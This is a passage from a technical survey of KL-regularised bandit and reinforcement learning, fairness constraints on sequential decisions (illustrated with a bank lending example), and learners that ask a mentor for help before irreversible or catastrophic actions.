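The typical error after n trials is about 1/√n. Without a penalty, the losses can also be of order 1/√n and add up to order √T, whereas with a penalty they are of order η/n and add up to order η log T. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, describe this as a change from first-order to second-order uncertainty.

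The quadratic behaviour begins only when the error is small enough. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studies decisions that unfold over many steps, with a simulator from which the learner can request data on any action in any state. The loss becomes quadratic once the error in the estimated values falls below 1/η. To come within ε of the best penalised score, the learner needs a number of observations proportional to

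1 / (ε × max(ε, 1/η)),

ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the problem. For η = 10 and ε = 0.001 this is 10,000, compared with 1,000,000 without a penalty. Liu also proves that, for small ε, no procedure can need substantially fewer, even if it chooses each observation in the light of the earlier ones.

If the penalty is very heavy, there is little to learn. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the reference rule's score is within η/8 of the best possible score, so at η = 0.08 a learner that ignores its data and follows the reference rule loses at most 0.01 a round. Liu proves a similar bound for decisions with many steps.

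The flat peak also reduces the effect of a wrong model class. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, suppose that even the best model in the class can be wrong about a reward by up to ζ. This adds a term of order ηTζ² to their regret bound. With η = 5 and ζ = 0.05, the term is 0.0125 a round, up to a constant factor. The learner has to know ζ or try several values. Hong and colleagues also warn that a KL penalty may not protect against broader kinds of reward error, especially if very large errors are not rare enough.

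### Two regimes

Zhao and colleagues used the penalty's shape to design a procedure called KL-UCB. They proved the first regret bound for online problems with contexts that grows only logarithmically with T and does not require the reference rule to cover the actions well. (An older bandit procedure has the same name, but it uses KL divergence to calculate confidence bounds and has no reference rule.) Ji and colleagues analyse a version for K unrelated actions, which repeats three steps:

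1. For each action, add the margin √(2 log(TK/δ) / n) to the average reward from its n trials so far, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. As before, δ is the accepted probability of error.
2. Multiply each action's reference probability by exp(η × optimistic estimate) and rescale.
3. Draw an action from these probabilities and record its reward.

KL-UCB uses optimistic estimates, as an ordinary upper confidence bound procedure does, but it draws its action at random because the best rule under the penalty is randomised.

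Ji and colleagues find two regimes, with bounds of the following orders:

| Penalty | Regret of KL-UCB | Least possible worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: η below √(T/K) | ηK log² T | ηK log(T/(η²K)) |
| Weak: η above √(T/K) | √(KT log T) | √(KT) / log K |

A rough calculation explains the strong regime. Suppose the reference rule uses all K actions equally. If the penalty is heavy enough, every good rule also uses each action about once every K rounds. After t rounds the learner has tried each action about t/K times, so its squared errors are about K/t and it loses about ηK/t in the next round. Over all T rounds it loses about ηK log T. In the weak regime the learner has to find the single best action. With an error of √(K/T), it loses about that much in every round, or √(KT) in total. Ignoring logarithms, the two totals are equal when η = √(T/K).

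With four actions and a million rounds, the factor ηK is 20 at η = 5 and 400 at η = 100. The changeover comes at η = 500, where ηK reaches 2,000, which equals √(KT). Weakening the penalty further does not change the order of regret.

Ji and colleagues simulated this case with η at 5, 20, 100 and 500 and with no penalty, and took the worst result over many sets of rewards. Without a penalty, regret grew like the square root of time after about the first 100 rounds. With a penalty, the growth of regret slowed over the run, and it slowed more for smaller η. In the strong regime, their upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of log T. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because the upper bound has to hold with high probability instead of on average.

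### Exploring without a bonus

The best penalised rule gives some probability to every action that the reference rule uses. A learner can therefore explore by sampling from the best rule for its current estimates, without adding a bonus for uncertainty. Computer scientists call this *greedy sampling*.

In the example of the bank with two models, a full loan at even odds is worth −0.01, so without a penalty the greedy bank refuses everyone. Suppose instead that the bank is penalised for departing from a reference rule of tossing a fair coin for each applicant, with η = 10. Lending then has a weight of exp(−0.1), or about 0.90, against 1 for refusing, so the bank lends to about 48 per cent of applicants and starts to find out who repays.

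In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the first guarantees for greedy sampling under a KL penalty when the learner sees only comparisons between pairs of responses. They point out that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalised rule multiplies each action's reference probability by between e^(−η) and e^η. If the reference probability is 0.1 and η is 1, the learner tries the action at least once in about 27 rounds on average, however bad it looks. The guarantee falls to once in about 1,500 rounds at η = 5, and once in about 220,000 at η = 10.

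*When Greedy Sampling Explores* later gave a bound for greedy sampling with observed rewards. If the model class contains N reward functions, one of them correct, regret is of order

η × e^(2η) × log T × log(NT/δ).

The proof first shows that the loss in a round is at most η times the average squared error of the estimated rewards, where the average is over a rule between the learner's rule and the best one. By standard results on least squares, the total squared error of the current estimate under all the rules the learner has used so far is at most of order log(NT/δ). No two of these rules differ in any action's probability by a factor of more than e^(2η), so the average squared error in round t is at most of order e^(2η) × log(NT/δ) / t. Summing 1/t over the rounds gives the factor of log T.

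Explicit optimism replaces e^(2η) × log T with the *eluder dimension* d. This number measures how often new cases can surprise a learner whose estimates already fit its data, and it can be large for a rich model class. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee if e^(2η) × log T is smaller than d. Over 10,000 rounds, the product is about 68 at η = 1 and 3,700 at η = 3. If d is 100, then ignoring constants, the greedy bound is better than the optimistic one at η = 1 but worse at η = 3. At η = 10, e^(2η) is about 485 million, which makes the greedy bound useless.

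The paper's simulations fit this pattern. With three contexts, three actions and five possible reward functions, greedy sampling had much lower regret than KL-UCB over 5,000 rounds for small and moderate η. KL-UCB did better once the penalty was weak enough, because greedy sampling could then keep choosing a poor action.

Optimism helps because a learner that overestimates an action takes it often and soon corrects the error, while an underestimate lasts because the learner rarely takes the action. In the example with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, bad luck might lead a greedy learner to estimate the second reward at 0. At η = 10 it would then try the second action about once in 68 rounds, although the best rule would take it 98 per cent of the time. At η = 50 it would try it about once in 200,000 rounds.

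Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh prove that optimism and posterior sampling both avoid the exponential factor. Posterior sampling here samples a model, then draws its action from the rule that is best for that model once the penalty is included. The regret of both procedures is also at most of order √T however weak the penalty is, whereas greedy sampling can have linear regret as the penalty vanishes. No matching lower bound is known for the joint effect of η, T and the size of the model class, so the greedy bound may overstate the regret at moderate η.

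### What low regret leaves out

All these bounds apply to regret on the penalised score. The best rule on that score can earn much less than the best unrestricted rule, as in the bank's case earlier. In the example with η = 1, the best rule on the penalised score earns 0.30 a round, while always taking the second action would earn 0.80, a difference of 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

A larger η reduces this loss. Always taking the action with the highest reward incurs a penalty of log(1/ρ)/η, where ρ is that action's reference probability. The best penalised rule earns at least as much after the penalty, so its expected reward is at most log(1/ρ)/η below the highest. If ρ is 0.1, η has to be at least 230 for this bound to guarantee a loss of no more than 100 over 10,000 rounds. With two actions, the slow regime begins at an η of about 71, so a penalty weak enough to give that guarantee is too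 weak for the fast learning rate.

Liu also concludes that, for decisions with many steps, a designer who uses the penalty only to approach the highest reward still needs about 1/ε² observations. The guarantee has to cover rewards that are nearly equal, but some problems are easier. In the example, the rewards differ by 0.6, and at η = 10 the best penalised rule already has a reward within 0.013 of the maximum. The faster rate helps a principal that wants to stay close to the reference rule for its own sake, or knows that a moderate η is enough.

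The quality of the reference rule matters just as much. If it takes the better action only once in a million rounds, the best penalised rule at η = 10 takes that action about four times in 10,000. The principal would need an η of about 23 for the penalised rule to take it half the time. If the reference rule never takes an action, the best penalised rule never takes it either, whatever the value of η, because the action's weight is zero multiplied by exp(η × reward). A bank whose reference rule refuses everyone therefore never lends under this objective, and its penalised regret is zero. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* assumes that the reference rule gives every action a positive probability, but that probability can be so small that the best penalised rule still rarely takes the better action.

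### Moving or learning the reference

A language model has too many possible responses for developers to calculate the best penalised rule directly, so they approach it by adjusting the model in small steps. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this can fail even if the original model is good. They measure the original model's *coverage* by the average number of responses one would have to draw from it to get an optimal one. In their example this number is at most 6, so drawing 600 responses and keeping the best would miss an optimal response at most 1 per cent of the time.

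REINFORCE, a basic training method that follows the slope of the score, can nevertheless be very slow on this example. Expected reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best response first collapses as other responses gain. The slope then becomes so small that training almost stops. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the highest reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε, even if the slope is exact. A KL penalty does not prevent this. For the final rule to come within ε of the highest reward, the penalty's weight 1/η can be at most of order ε, and a penalty this light starts to pull the model back only after the collapse.

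Huang and colleagues propose using a strong penalty and regularly resetting the reference to the latest rule. If the learner solves each stage exactly, k stages multiply the original probabilities by exp(kη × reward). In the example with two actions, ten stages at η = 1 raise the second action's probability from 0.10 to 0.98, exactly as one stage at η = 10 would, but each stage is a small, easy step. For models that adjust only a final layer over fixed features, Huang and colleagues prove that the original model's coverage governs how much training this method needs. However, the penalty no longer keeps the final rule close to the original, so a principal that wanted to preserve the original behaviour would have to limit the number of resets.

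In other applications the trusted rule is a person's behaviour, and the designer has only a learned imitation of it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that penalising distance from an imitation is less robust than penalising distance from the trusted rule itself. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the imitation gives it a probability of one in a million to allow for uncertainty. If that action scores 1 and everything else scores 0.2, the best penalised rule at η = 20 takes it about 90 per cent of the time. If the reference were the person's rule, the action's probability would be zero.

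The paper instead recommends a pessimistic imitation, which withholds probability from actions that the person might never take. If the imitation is cautious enough, the penalty is at least as strong as one based on the trusted rule. But it can also be so cautious that it gives every action zero probability. The penalty is then infinite for every rule, so the learner can't use the objective to choose between them.

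## Keeping later decisions consistent with earlier ones

The reference rules discussed so far were fixed before the decision-maker began to learn. A principal may also want each new decision to be consistent with earlier ones. Courts, for example, follow precedent, and shoppers often judge a price by what other people paid. Gupta and Kamble study a principal that must treat similar people similarly while it learns which of finitely many models is true.

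They start from *individual fairness*, a condition that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012. It requires a measure d(c, c′) of how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision. A decision rule φ is *K-Lipschitz* if, for any two contexts,

|φ(c) − φ(c′)| ≤ K × d(c, c′).

This condition applies to a fixed rule, but a learning procedure may change its rule from one round to the next. Gupta and Kamble extend the condition to cover such changes in two ways. If x_t is the decision in round t, *fairness across time* requires

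|x_t − x_s| ≤ K × d(c_t, c_s) for every pair of rounds s and t,

while *fairness in hindsight* requires only

x_t ≥ x_s − K × d(c_t, c_s) for every earlier round s.

In the loan example, suppose as before that loans to younger and older applicants may differ by at most 0.5, and that applicants in the same age group are treated as identical. If the bank lends 0.2 to a younger applicant in March and 0.8 to another in June, it violates fairness across time but not fairness in hindsight, because the June applicant has no complaint when she gets her loan. After June, the bank must lend at least 0.8 to every younger applicant and at least 0.3 to every older one.

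### Known and unknown models

If the bank knows that model A is true, it follows the best fixed fair rule in every round. That rule satisfies both conditions and earns 0.035 a round, as before, so neither condition costs the bank anything.

The bank also cannot gain much by changing its loans over time. Under fairness in hindsight, past decisions set a minimum loan for each group. Gupta and Kamble show that these minimums always form a K-Lipschitz rule, so a bank that lent exactly the minimum would earn no more than the best fixed fair rule. It can earn extra by lending more to a group, but this permanently raises that group's minimum. Since loans can rise only from 0 to 1, the total extra gain under model A is at most 0.14, however many applicants there are.

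The two conditions have very different effects if the bank does not know which model is true. Under fairness across time, it must repeat its first decision for each age group forever, and it usually meets both groups within a few rounds. If it refuses both, it loses 350 over 10,000 rounds under either model. If it lends 0.5 to the younger group and nothing to the older, it has no regret under A, but under B it earns −0.04 a round and falls 750 behind. It will soon have enough data to see the mistake, but it cannot change either loan.

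Gupta and Kamble prove that regret is linear whenever two of the possible models each have a unique best fair rule and those rules differ. Some context then calls for different decisions under the two models, so any first decision there is wrong under at least one of them. Letting K grow with the time between two decisions does not help, because the distance between identical applicants is zero, and so is any multiple of it.

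### Cautious Fair Exploration

Fairness in hindsight allows decisions to rise, so the bank can start low and lend more once it knows whom to lend to. Gupta and Kamble call their procedure for doing this Cautious Fair Exploration, or CaFE. It has three steps:

1. Give everyone the same small decision ε, and update the log-likelihood ratio between each pair of models after every outcome.
2. Stop when the evidence for one model has reached T to 1 against every rival, which means a log-likelihood ratio of log T.
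3. For the remaining rounds, use the best K-Lipschitz rule for that model among the rules that never go below ε.

The procedure is always fair in hindsight because everyone gets the same decision during the test, the final rule is K-Lipschitz, and nobody gets less after the test than people got during it.

The bank's choice of ε involves a trade-off. A large ε forces it to keep lending that much to people who are likely to default. A small ε may produce so little information that the test takes most of the horizon. Let L(ε) be the expected evidence per round when everyone gets ε, for the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. With N models, the regret bound is roughly the sum of three terms, each multiplied by a constant for how strongly payoffs depend on the decision:

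(N − 1) × log T / L(ε) + 1 + Tε.

The first term is the loss from the test. The second covers a wrong verdict, which has probability about 1/T and can cause a loss proportional to T. The third is the loss from the minimum decision ε in later rounds.

Suppose that L(ε) shrinks no faster than ε^M as ε approaches zero. The exponent M then measures how quickly information vanishes as decisions get smaller. Ignoring the logarithm, the first and third terms are equal when ε = T^(−1/(M+1)), which gives regret of order

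T^(M/(M+1)) × log T.

If M = 0, small decisions are about as informative as large ones, and regret is of order log T with ε = 1/T. (The theorem also assumes that the probability of the rarest outcome shrinks no faster than some power of ε.)

### The loan calculation

In the original example, default risk depends only on age, so M = 0 and the bank can start with ε = 0.0001. The test takes about 35 rounds, as it did with full loans. During the test the bank earns almost nothing, which is 0.035 a round less than it would earn under the best fair rule, or about 1.2 less in total. The minimum loan and the risk of a wrong verdict add less than 0.1 to this shortfall.

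This case may be unrealistic because, if a full loan is $10,000, the bank lends everyone one dollar and assumes that people default on it as often as on $10,000. Suppose instead that risk is proportional to the size of the loan, so that under model A a loan of x defaults with probability 0.05x for a younger applicant and 0.30x for an older one. The evidence per round is then about 0.22x for small loans, so M = 1. The theorem's recommended ε is 0.01, and its bound is of order √T log T, or about 920 before constants. With loans of 0.01, fewer than one in 500 defaults, and the test lasts about 4,100 rounds. The best fair rule now earns 0.077 a round and the bank earns 0.002 a round during the test, so the bank loses about 310 relative to that rule.

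The bank can avoid most of this loss. If risk falls to zero with the size of the loan, a small enough loan to anyone is profitable, so the best rule refuses nobody. Here the best fair rule lends about 0.905 to the safer group and 0.405 to the riskier one. The bank can start by lending 0.405 to everyone, since it would never want to lend less under either model. The test then takes about 96 rounds, and the bank loses about 3. Gupta and Kamble recommend starting from the lowest optimal decision whenever it is above zero, and regret can then be of order log T again.

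The slower rate matters when the best decision for some people is zero and small decisions reveal little. For example, let x be the probability that an applicant gets a full loan, and keep the original default risks. The bank learns nothing from applicants it refuses, so the evidence per round is 0.26x and M = 1. But the best rule sets x = 0 for the riskier group.

| What the bank chooses | Starting decision ε | Length of test, in rounds | Regret over 10,000 rounds |
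|---|---|---|---|
| Loan size; risk does not depend on it | 0.0001 | 35 | 1.3 |
| Loan size; risk proportional to it | 0.01 | 4,100 | 310 |
| The same, starting at the lowest best loan | 0.405 | 96 | 3 |
| Probability of a full loan | 0.01 | 3,500 | 124 |

These figures are slightly optimistic, because the last outcome usually makes the evidence overshoot the threshold. The theorem gives only how ε should shrink as T grows, and the best value for a given T depends on the payoffs. In the last row, a starting probability of 0.1 would reduce regret to about 22, because a higher minimum for the riskier group also lets the bank lend more to the safer group under the fairness limit.

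### Why the evidence has to be so strong

The bank cannot lower its loans again, so it has to wait until the evidence for the model that favours higher loans reaches T to 1. Suppose it raised its loans at 100 to 1 instead. If the model were false, the evidence could still reach that level by luck with a probability of up to about 1 in 100, and the bank would then incur a loss in every later round. Its expected loss could therefore grow in proportion to T.

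Gupta and Kamble turn this argument into lower bounds. For each M above zero, they construct a problem with two models in which any procedure that is fair in hindsight and does well under both models has regret of almost T^(M/(M+1)) under one of them. Without the fairness condition, one large decision in the first round would reveal the true model, and total regret would be at most 1. They also give an example with M = 0 where regret must grow like log T under fairness in hindsight but can stay bounded without it. If small decisions reveal nothing, for example because everyone repays loans below a certain size, linear regret may be unavoidable.

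The bank also needs to know the horizon T in advance. It cannot start with a short horizon and restart with a longer one each time the horizon runs out, as a designer often can when T is unknown, because fairness in hindsight prevents it from returning to small loans. A bank that expects 100 applicants would stop its test at 100 to 1, after about 18 rounds in the original example. If a million applicants come, it may have settled on the wrong model with too little evidence. A bank that expects a million would test for about 53 rounds, more than half of its business if only 100 come. Gupta and Kamble prove that no procedure that is fair in hindsight can do well at both lengths in their M = 0 example.

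A mistake is sometimes partly reversible. If A is true but the bank has adopted B's rule, the bank lends 0.5 to older applicants and almost nothing to younger ones. It cannot reduce the older applicants' loans, but it can raise the younger ones' to 1. It then earns 0.03 a round, only 0.005 less than the best fair rule earns. CaFE does not make this correction because it does not use outcomes after the test.

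### Who counts as similar

All of this assumes the bank has an agreed measure of the distance between applicants. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) replaces the measure with a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot state a formula. The regulator points out violations, and the learner uses them to estimate the measure, which must belong to a particular mathematical family. The number of violations grows only as log T, and regret against the best fair rule is of order √T.

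*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) drops the assumption about the family. Its auditor reviews each round's decisions and tries to identify one pair of people whom the learner has treated unfairly. Regret and the number of violations both still grow more slowly than T. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) adds more efficient algorithms, including some for learners with only partial information about outcomes. These procedures learn from violations, so some people get unfair decisions during learning, whereas CaFE has no violations if its measure is right. Gupta and Kamble hope that designers can combine the two approaches.

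The moral question remains even with an auditor. Fleisher (2021) argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that nobody can say which applicants are similar without first deciding which differences may fairly count. Two college applicants with equal grades are similar if family wealth is irrelevant, but someone has to judge whether it is. Human auditors may also share the same biases, which more feedback will not cancel out. In the loan example, the permitted gap of 0.5 between age groups halves what the bank can earn, and the data on defaults cannot show whether 0.5 is the right figure.

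Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, similarly object that the Lipschitz condition leaves the hard part to whoever supplies the measure. They also point out that the condition can be too strict for yes-or-no decisions. If applicants vary continuously, with no gaps, the only Lipschitz rules are to accept everyone or reject everyone. A bank can avoid this by choosing loan sizes or approval probabilities instead.

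Ben-David and colleagues also want a fairness condition to identify who has been treated worse, which the original definition does not do. Fairness in hindsight does, but only because it assumes that everyone ranks decisions the same way. This assumption is reasonable for prices and prison sentences. It is less clearly so for loans, since a large loan can ruin a borrower who cannot repay it, and it is false for many medical treatments, where a higher dose may help one patient and harm another. Gupta and Kamble extend their method to decisions with several components, but the method still assumes that everyone prefers more of each component.

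### Without a finite list of models

CaFE needs a finite list of models, and a bank may be unable to list the possible models. If M is above zero, CaFE's regret bound also grows in proportion to the number of rivals. Gupta and Kamble do not know whether a better procedure could avoid this growth.

*Multi-armed Bandit Requiring Monotone Arm Sequences* (Chen, 2021) shows how much the finite list helps. It studies the choice of a number that may only rise, such as the price of a new product or the dose in an early clinical trial. If we assume only that the payoff changes gradually with that number, regret is at least T/4 in the worst case, because the learner may reach a peak in payoff without knowing whether a higher one lies further on. It can find out only by going past the first peak, and then it cannot return.

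If the payoff has only one peak and the learner can only raise its decision, the best possible regret over T rounds is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithms, compared with T^(2/3) when the learner can also lower it. Chen's procedure raises the decision in equal steps and stops when the current payoff is clearly lower than an earlier one. For 10,000 rounds, it uses steps of 0.1 with 100 trials at each.

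Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, obtain about √T for one or two groups by assuming that each group's payoff follows a smooth curve that bends downward everywhere, with known limits on how sharply it bends. Their procedure tries one decision and then a slightly higher one to estimate the slope. It then calculates its next jump from the lower point, which keeps it from passing the peak. Because payoffs are noisy, telling two close points apart takes many trials, so the procedure starts with a wide gap and narrows it near the peak. Apart from logarithmic factors, √T is the best possible rate, even for a learner that can lower its decisions. For more than two groups, they prove a bound of order T^(2/3) and conjecture that √T is possible.

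They also generalise the definition so that the permitted difference between two groups can depend on the direction. For example, young people might never pay more than adults, while adults pay at most $5 more than young people. They suggest two further relaxations: letting decisions for the same group fall slightly, and letting old decisions matter less over time. Gupta and Kamble had argued against using time in this way, because the bank could then treat one person well, later treat a similar person badly, and cite only the date as its reason.

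### The first applicants

When risk is proportional to loan size and ε is 0.01, about 4,100 people get one hundredth of a full loan. Later applicants identical to them get 40 or 90 times as much. Fairness in hindsight permits this because each early applicant got at least as much as anyone similar before her. A bank that refused every applicant would also satisfy the condition. Fleisher uses the example of a college that rejects everyone to show that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness, since applicants who would have succeeded there can still complain.

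People who know how the bank learns may try to apply later. Gupta and Kamble reply that someone who needs a loan usually cannot wait long. But then the people with the most urgent needs may receive most of the smaller loans that the bank makes while it is still learning. If these people belong disproportionately to one social group, that group will get smaller loans on average, even though the bank follows the same procedure for everyone. Gupta and Kamble acknowledge this problem and doubt that a bank could learn good decisions in such a case while satisfying both fairness in hindsight and fairness between groups.

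Raghavan (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on current ones. If users are diverse enough, a learner may get all the data it needs while choosing what looks best for each of them, without imposing that burden. This would not help the bank with two age groups, which would refuse both at even odds. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) takes the burden as given and proposes sharing it between groups using John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains.

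Whether early applicants were treated fairly also depends on when one checks. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) distinguishes checking at the end of a process from checking at regular intervals or after every step. CaFE passes Gupta and Kamble's test at every step, but comparing all 10,000 loans at the end would show that thousands of people got far less than others just like them. A bank can reduce this difference by starting with larger loans, as in the case with a minimum of 0.405. But if some applicants should get nothing, larger early loans also commit the bank to lending to such applicants forever.

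## Asking for help before an irreversible action

Some mistakes rule out all future reward, unlike a bank's bad loans, which still let it earn from other customers. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a *trap* if entering it makes regret grow in proportion to the horizon, whatever the decision-maker does afterwards. In her simplest example, one action gives a reward of 1 each round and another leads to a state that gives no reward forever. If the learner does not know which action is which, its first choice determines whether it can get any reward after that. However it randomises that choice, for one of the two possible assignments of the actions it loses on average at least half of the available reward, or at least 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

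The exploration procedures described earlier would lead the learner into such a trap, because they try any action that might be the best. A reward budget does not help either, since no budget covers the loss of all future reward. Kosoy notes that most regret guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes. After each episode, either the process starts afresh or the measure of regret ignores the effects of earlier mistakes. If the measure ignores those effects, a learner in a trap has no further regret, because it has no better action available.

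A learner cannot avoid large losses just by refusing to experiment. In a comment on her essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy describes a choice between three actions. The first leads to a trap where every reward is 0, the second gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing, and the third gives a reward of 1. Suppose the learner can identify only the second action. If it takes that action for 10,000 rounds, it misses out on a total reward of 10,000. If it tries one of the others, it has an even chance of missing out on just as much. To do better, it needs information from someone who already knows more.

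### When only the mentor knows the reward

In delegative inverse reinforcement learning, the learner can hand any decision to a mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. The mentor knows the environment and the reward. The learner never sees the reward, so it has to infer what is valuable from the mentor's actions.

The mentor can make mistakes, but serious ones must be rare. The loss from an action is the share of all achievable future reward that it gives up. The mentor's probability of taking an action must be at most exp(−β × loss) times the probability of its most likely action, where β measures how rational the mentor is. Kosoy gives later rewards gradually less weight, and T is roughly the number of rounds that matter. Idling for one round has a loss of about 1/T, while entering the trap has a loss of 1. If T is a million and β is 50,000, the mentor's chance of entering the trap is at most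 e^(−50,000), which is effectively zero. But the mentor need only be about 5 per cent more likely to take the rewarding action than to idle.

Suppose the learner does not know which of the three actions is which. It can delegate at first, note which action the mentor takes most often, and use that action from then on. After 10,000 delegations, it will have lost about 4,900 and will pick the rewarding action more than 99 per cent of the time. If it always delegated, it would lose about 490,000, because the mentor idles almost half the time.

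In general, the learner keeps a probability for each hypothesis about the environment and the mentor, and delegates when every action's expected loss is too high. A comment on the essay explains how to set this limit. If the learner acts alone only when the expected loss is below c/β, its expected loss from acting alone is at most cT/β over T rounds. It also needs about 1/c² delegations, each with a loss of about 1/β. Setting c = T^(−1/3) makes the two totals equal, at about T^(2/3)/β each. The total loss shrinks to zero as a share of the achievable reward only if β grows faster than T^(2/3).

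Kosoy also considers a mentor who is uncertain about the environment. If the learner's prior treats the mentor's beliefs as well calibrated, the learner does about as well as anyone could with those beliefs. It cannot be sure of doing better, because the same action may be a trap in one environment and essential in another. If nothing distinguishes the two environments beforehand, no procedure can guarantee the best result in both.

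### When the learner sees the reward

The learner can manage with a less rational mentor if it sees the reward itself. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, proved this for finite *Markov decision processes*, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A mentor is *ε-sane* if it meets two conditions in every state:

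- It never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run.
- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above ε.

The 2019 paper gives a full algorithm. The learner starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's behaviour.

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, choose a hypothesis and its best rule by Thompson sampling.
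2. Before taking the action this rule recommends, check it against every remaining hypothesis. If the mentor might take the action under all of them, take it. If the mentor would never take it under one or more of them, delegate.
3. Update the probabilities using the new state and, after a delegation, the mentor's action.
4. Discard every hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis in use, take any action that passes the check in step 2 until the interval ends, and delegate when none passes.

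The check works because a sane mentor never takes a ruinous action, so any action the mentor might take is safe. The learner discards unlikely hypotheses, accepting a small risk so that it doesn't ask for help whenever disaster is remotely possible.

The three-action example has six hypotheses, one for each way of matching the actions to their effects. Suppose the mentor takes the rewarding action one time in ten and otherwise idles. At first, each action is the trap under two hypotheses, so the learner delegates. If the mentor idles, the learner finds out which action is idle but still cannot tell the other two apart. Once the mentor takes the rewarding action, the learner sees the reward and can repeat that action without delegating. This takes ten delegations on average. Without seeing the reward, the learner needed thousands of delegations to tell which action a much more active mentor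 preferred.

Kosoy proves that regret is of order T^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4). The number of delegations is limited because each one helps the learner tell its hypotheses apart. The learner delegates a recommended action only if the mentor takes it with a probability above ε under one remaining hypothesis and never takes it under another. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, so the learner gains information of at least order ηε on average from seeing the mentor's choice. The initial uncertainty is only log N, so the learner can delegate at most about log N/(ηε) times. A higher η lowers this limit but makes the learner more likely to discard the true hypothesis.

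The guarantee is loose for short horizons. With six hypotheses, three actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the horizon is over a million rounds, even if its unspecified constant is 1. The learner must also know the horizon in advance.

### Does the proof assume away the traps?

Michael Cohen objected to one line of a proof in the 2017 essay, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In that line, Kosoy assumes that every state can be reached from the starting state and discards any that can't. Cohen said that this might leave only one state, and that the result seemed to apply only to *ergodic* processes, in which the decision-maker can always get back to any state.

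The reachability assumption discards only states that no sequence of actions could reach from the start. In the three-action example, the trap is one action away, so it stays in the problem even though the agent cannot leave it. The assumption is also part of an extension about corrupted mentors, and the essay's main theorem does not depend on it. The theorem in Kosoy's 2019 paper has no reachability condition. It covers finite processes with traps, provided the mentor is sane under every hypothesis and one of the hypotheses is true.

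The restriction to finite processes matters more. *Why DRL doesn’t work for arbitrary environments* gives a counterexample in which having a sane mentor is not enough. According to the essay, one could also forbid the mentor to take actions whose losses are small but far in the future, but this condition may be too strict.

### The chance of avoiding every catastrophe

A hospital could hardly list every possible kind of patient and calculate a probability for each hypothesis about them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead uses a measure of similarity between cases. The method is intended for supervised systems such as surgical robots and driverless vehicles.

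In each round, the learner sees a context and either acts or asks the mentor, whose action it then takes. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a in context x avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these payoffs, so regret is

Regret(T) = (product of payoffs under the mentor's rule) − (product of payoffs under the learner's actions).

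This total has to approach zero as T grows, so a small average loss is not enough. If each round is 99.9 per cent safe, the chance of getting through 10,000 rounds safely is about 1 in 22,000.

The learner never observes the payoffs, since in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It therefore relies on *local generalisation*, the assumption that an action the mentor took in a similar case is almost as safe in the present one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in context x,

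|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. If the mentor ordered a biopsy for one patient, ordering one for a very similar patient should be nearly as safe as whatever the mentor would do for her.

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues show this by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds only 0.000025 to the risk of catastrophe on average, but about 450,000 of them reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to roughly 1 in 80,000, whereas the mentor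 would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove that any learner whose number of questions grows more slowly than T can face a problem like this, in which its regret approaches 1.

The learner can succeed if the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that is simple enough. A finite *Littlestone dimension* is sufficient. This is the number of mistakes that even the best learner may have to make if it sees the right action after every round. A finite *VC dimension* also suffices if the contexts are random enough not to concentrate on a few points. The VC dimension is the largest number of contexts on which the class can produce every pattern of actions.

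The algorithm for these cases has two parts. The first part gives a weight to each rule in the class, or in a finite approximation of the class if necessary. It questions the mentor in randomly chosen rounds, lowers the weights of rules that gave the wrong answer, and picks a rule at random according to the weights. This limits the number of mistakes. The second part looks for an earlier case, close to the present one, in which the mentor took the action the chosen rule recommends. If there is none, the learner asks the mentor. Otherwise, local generalisation guarantees that the recommended action is worse than the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two cases.

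When each case has n numerical features, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to logarithmic factors, and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner could also earn high reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions.

### From safety to reward

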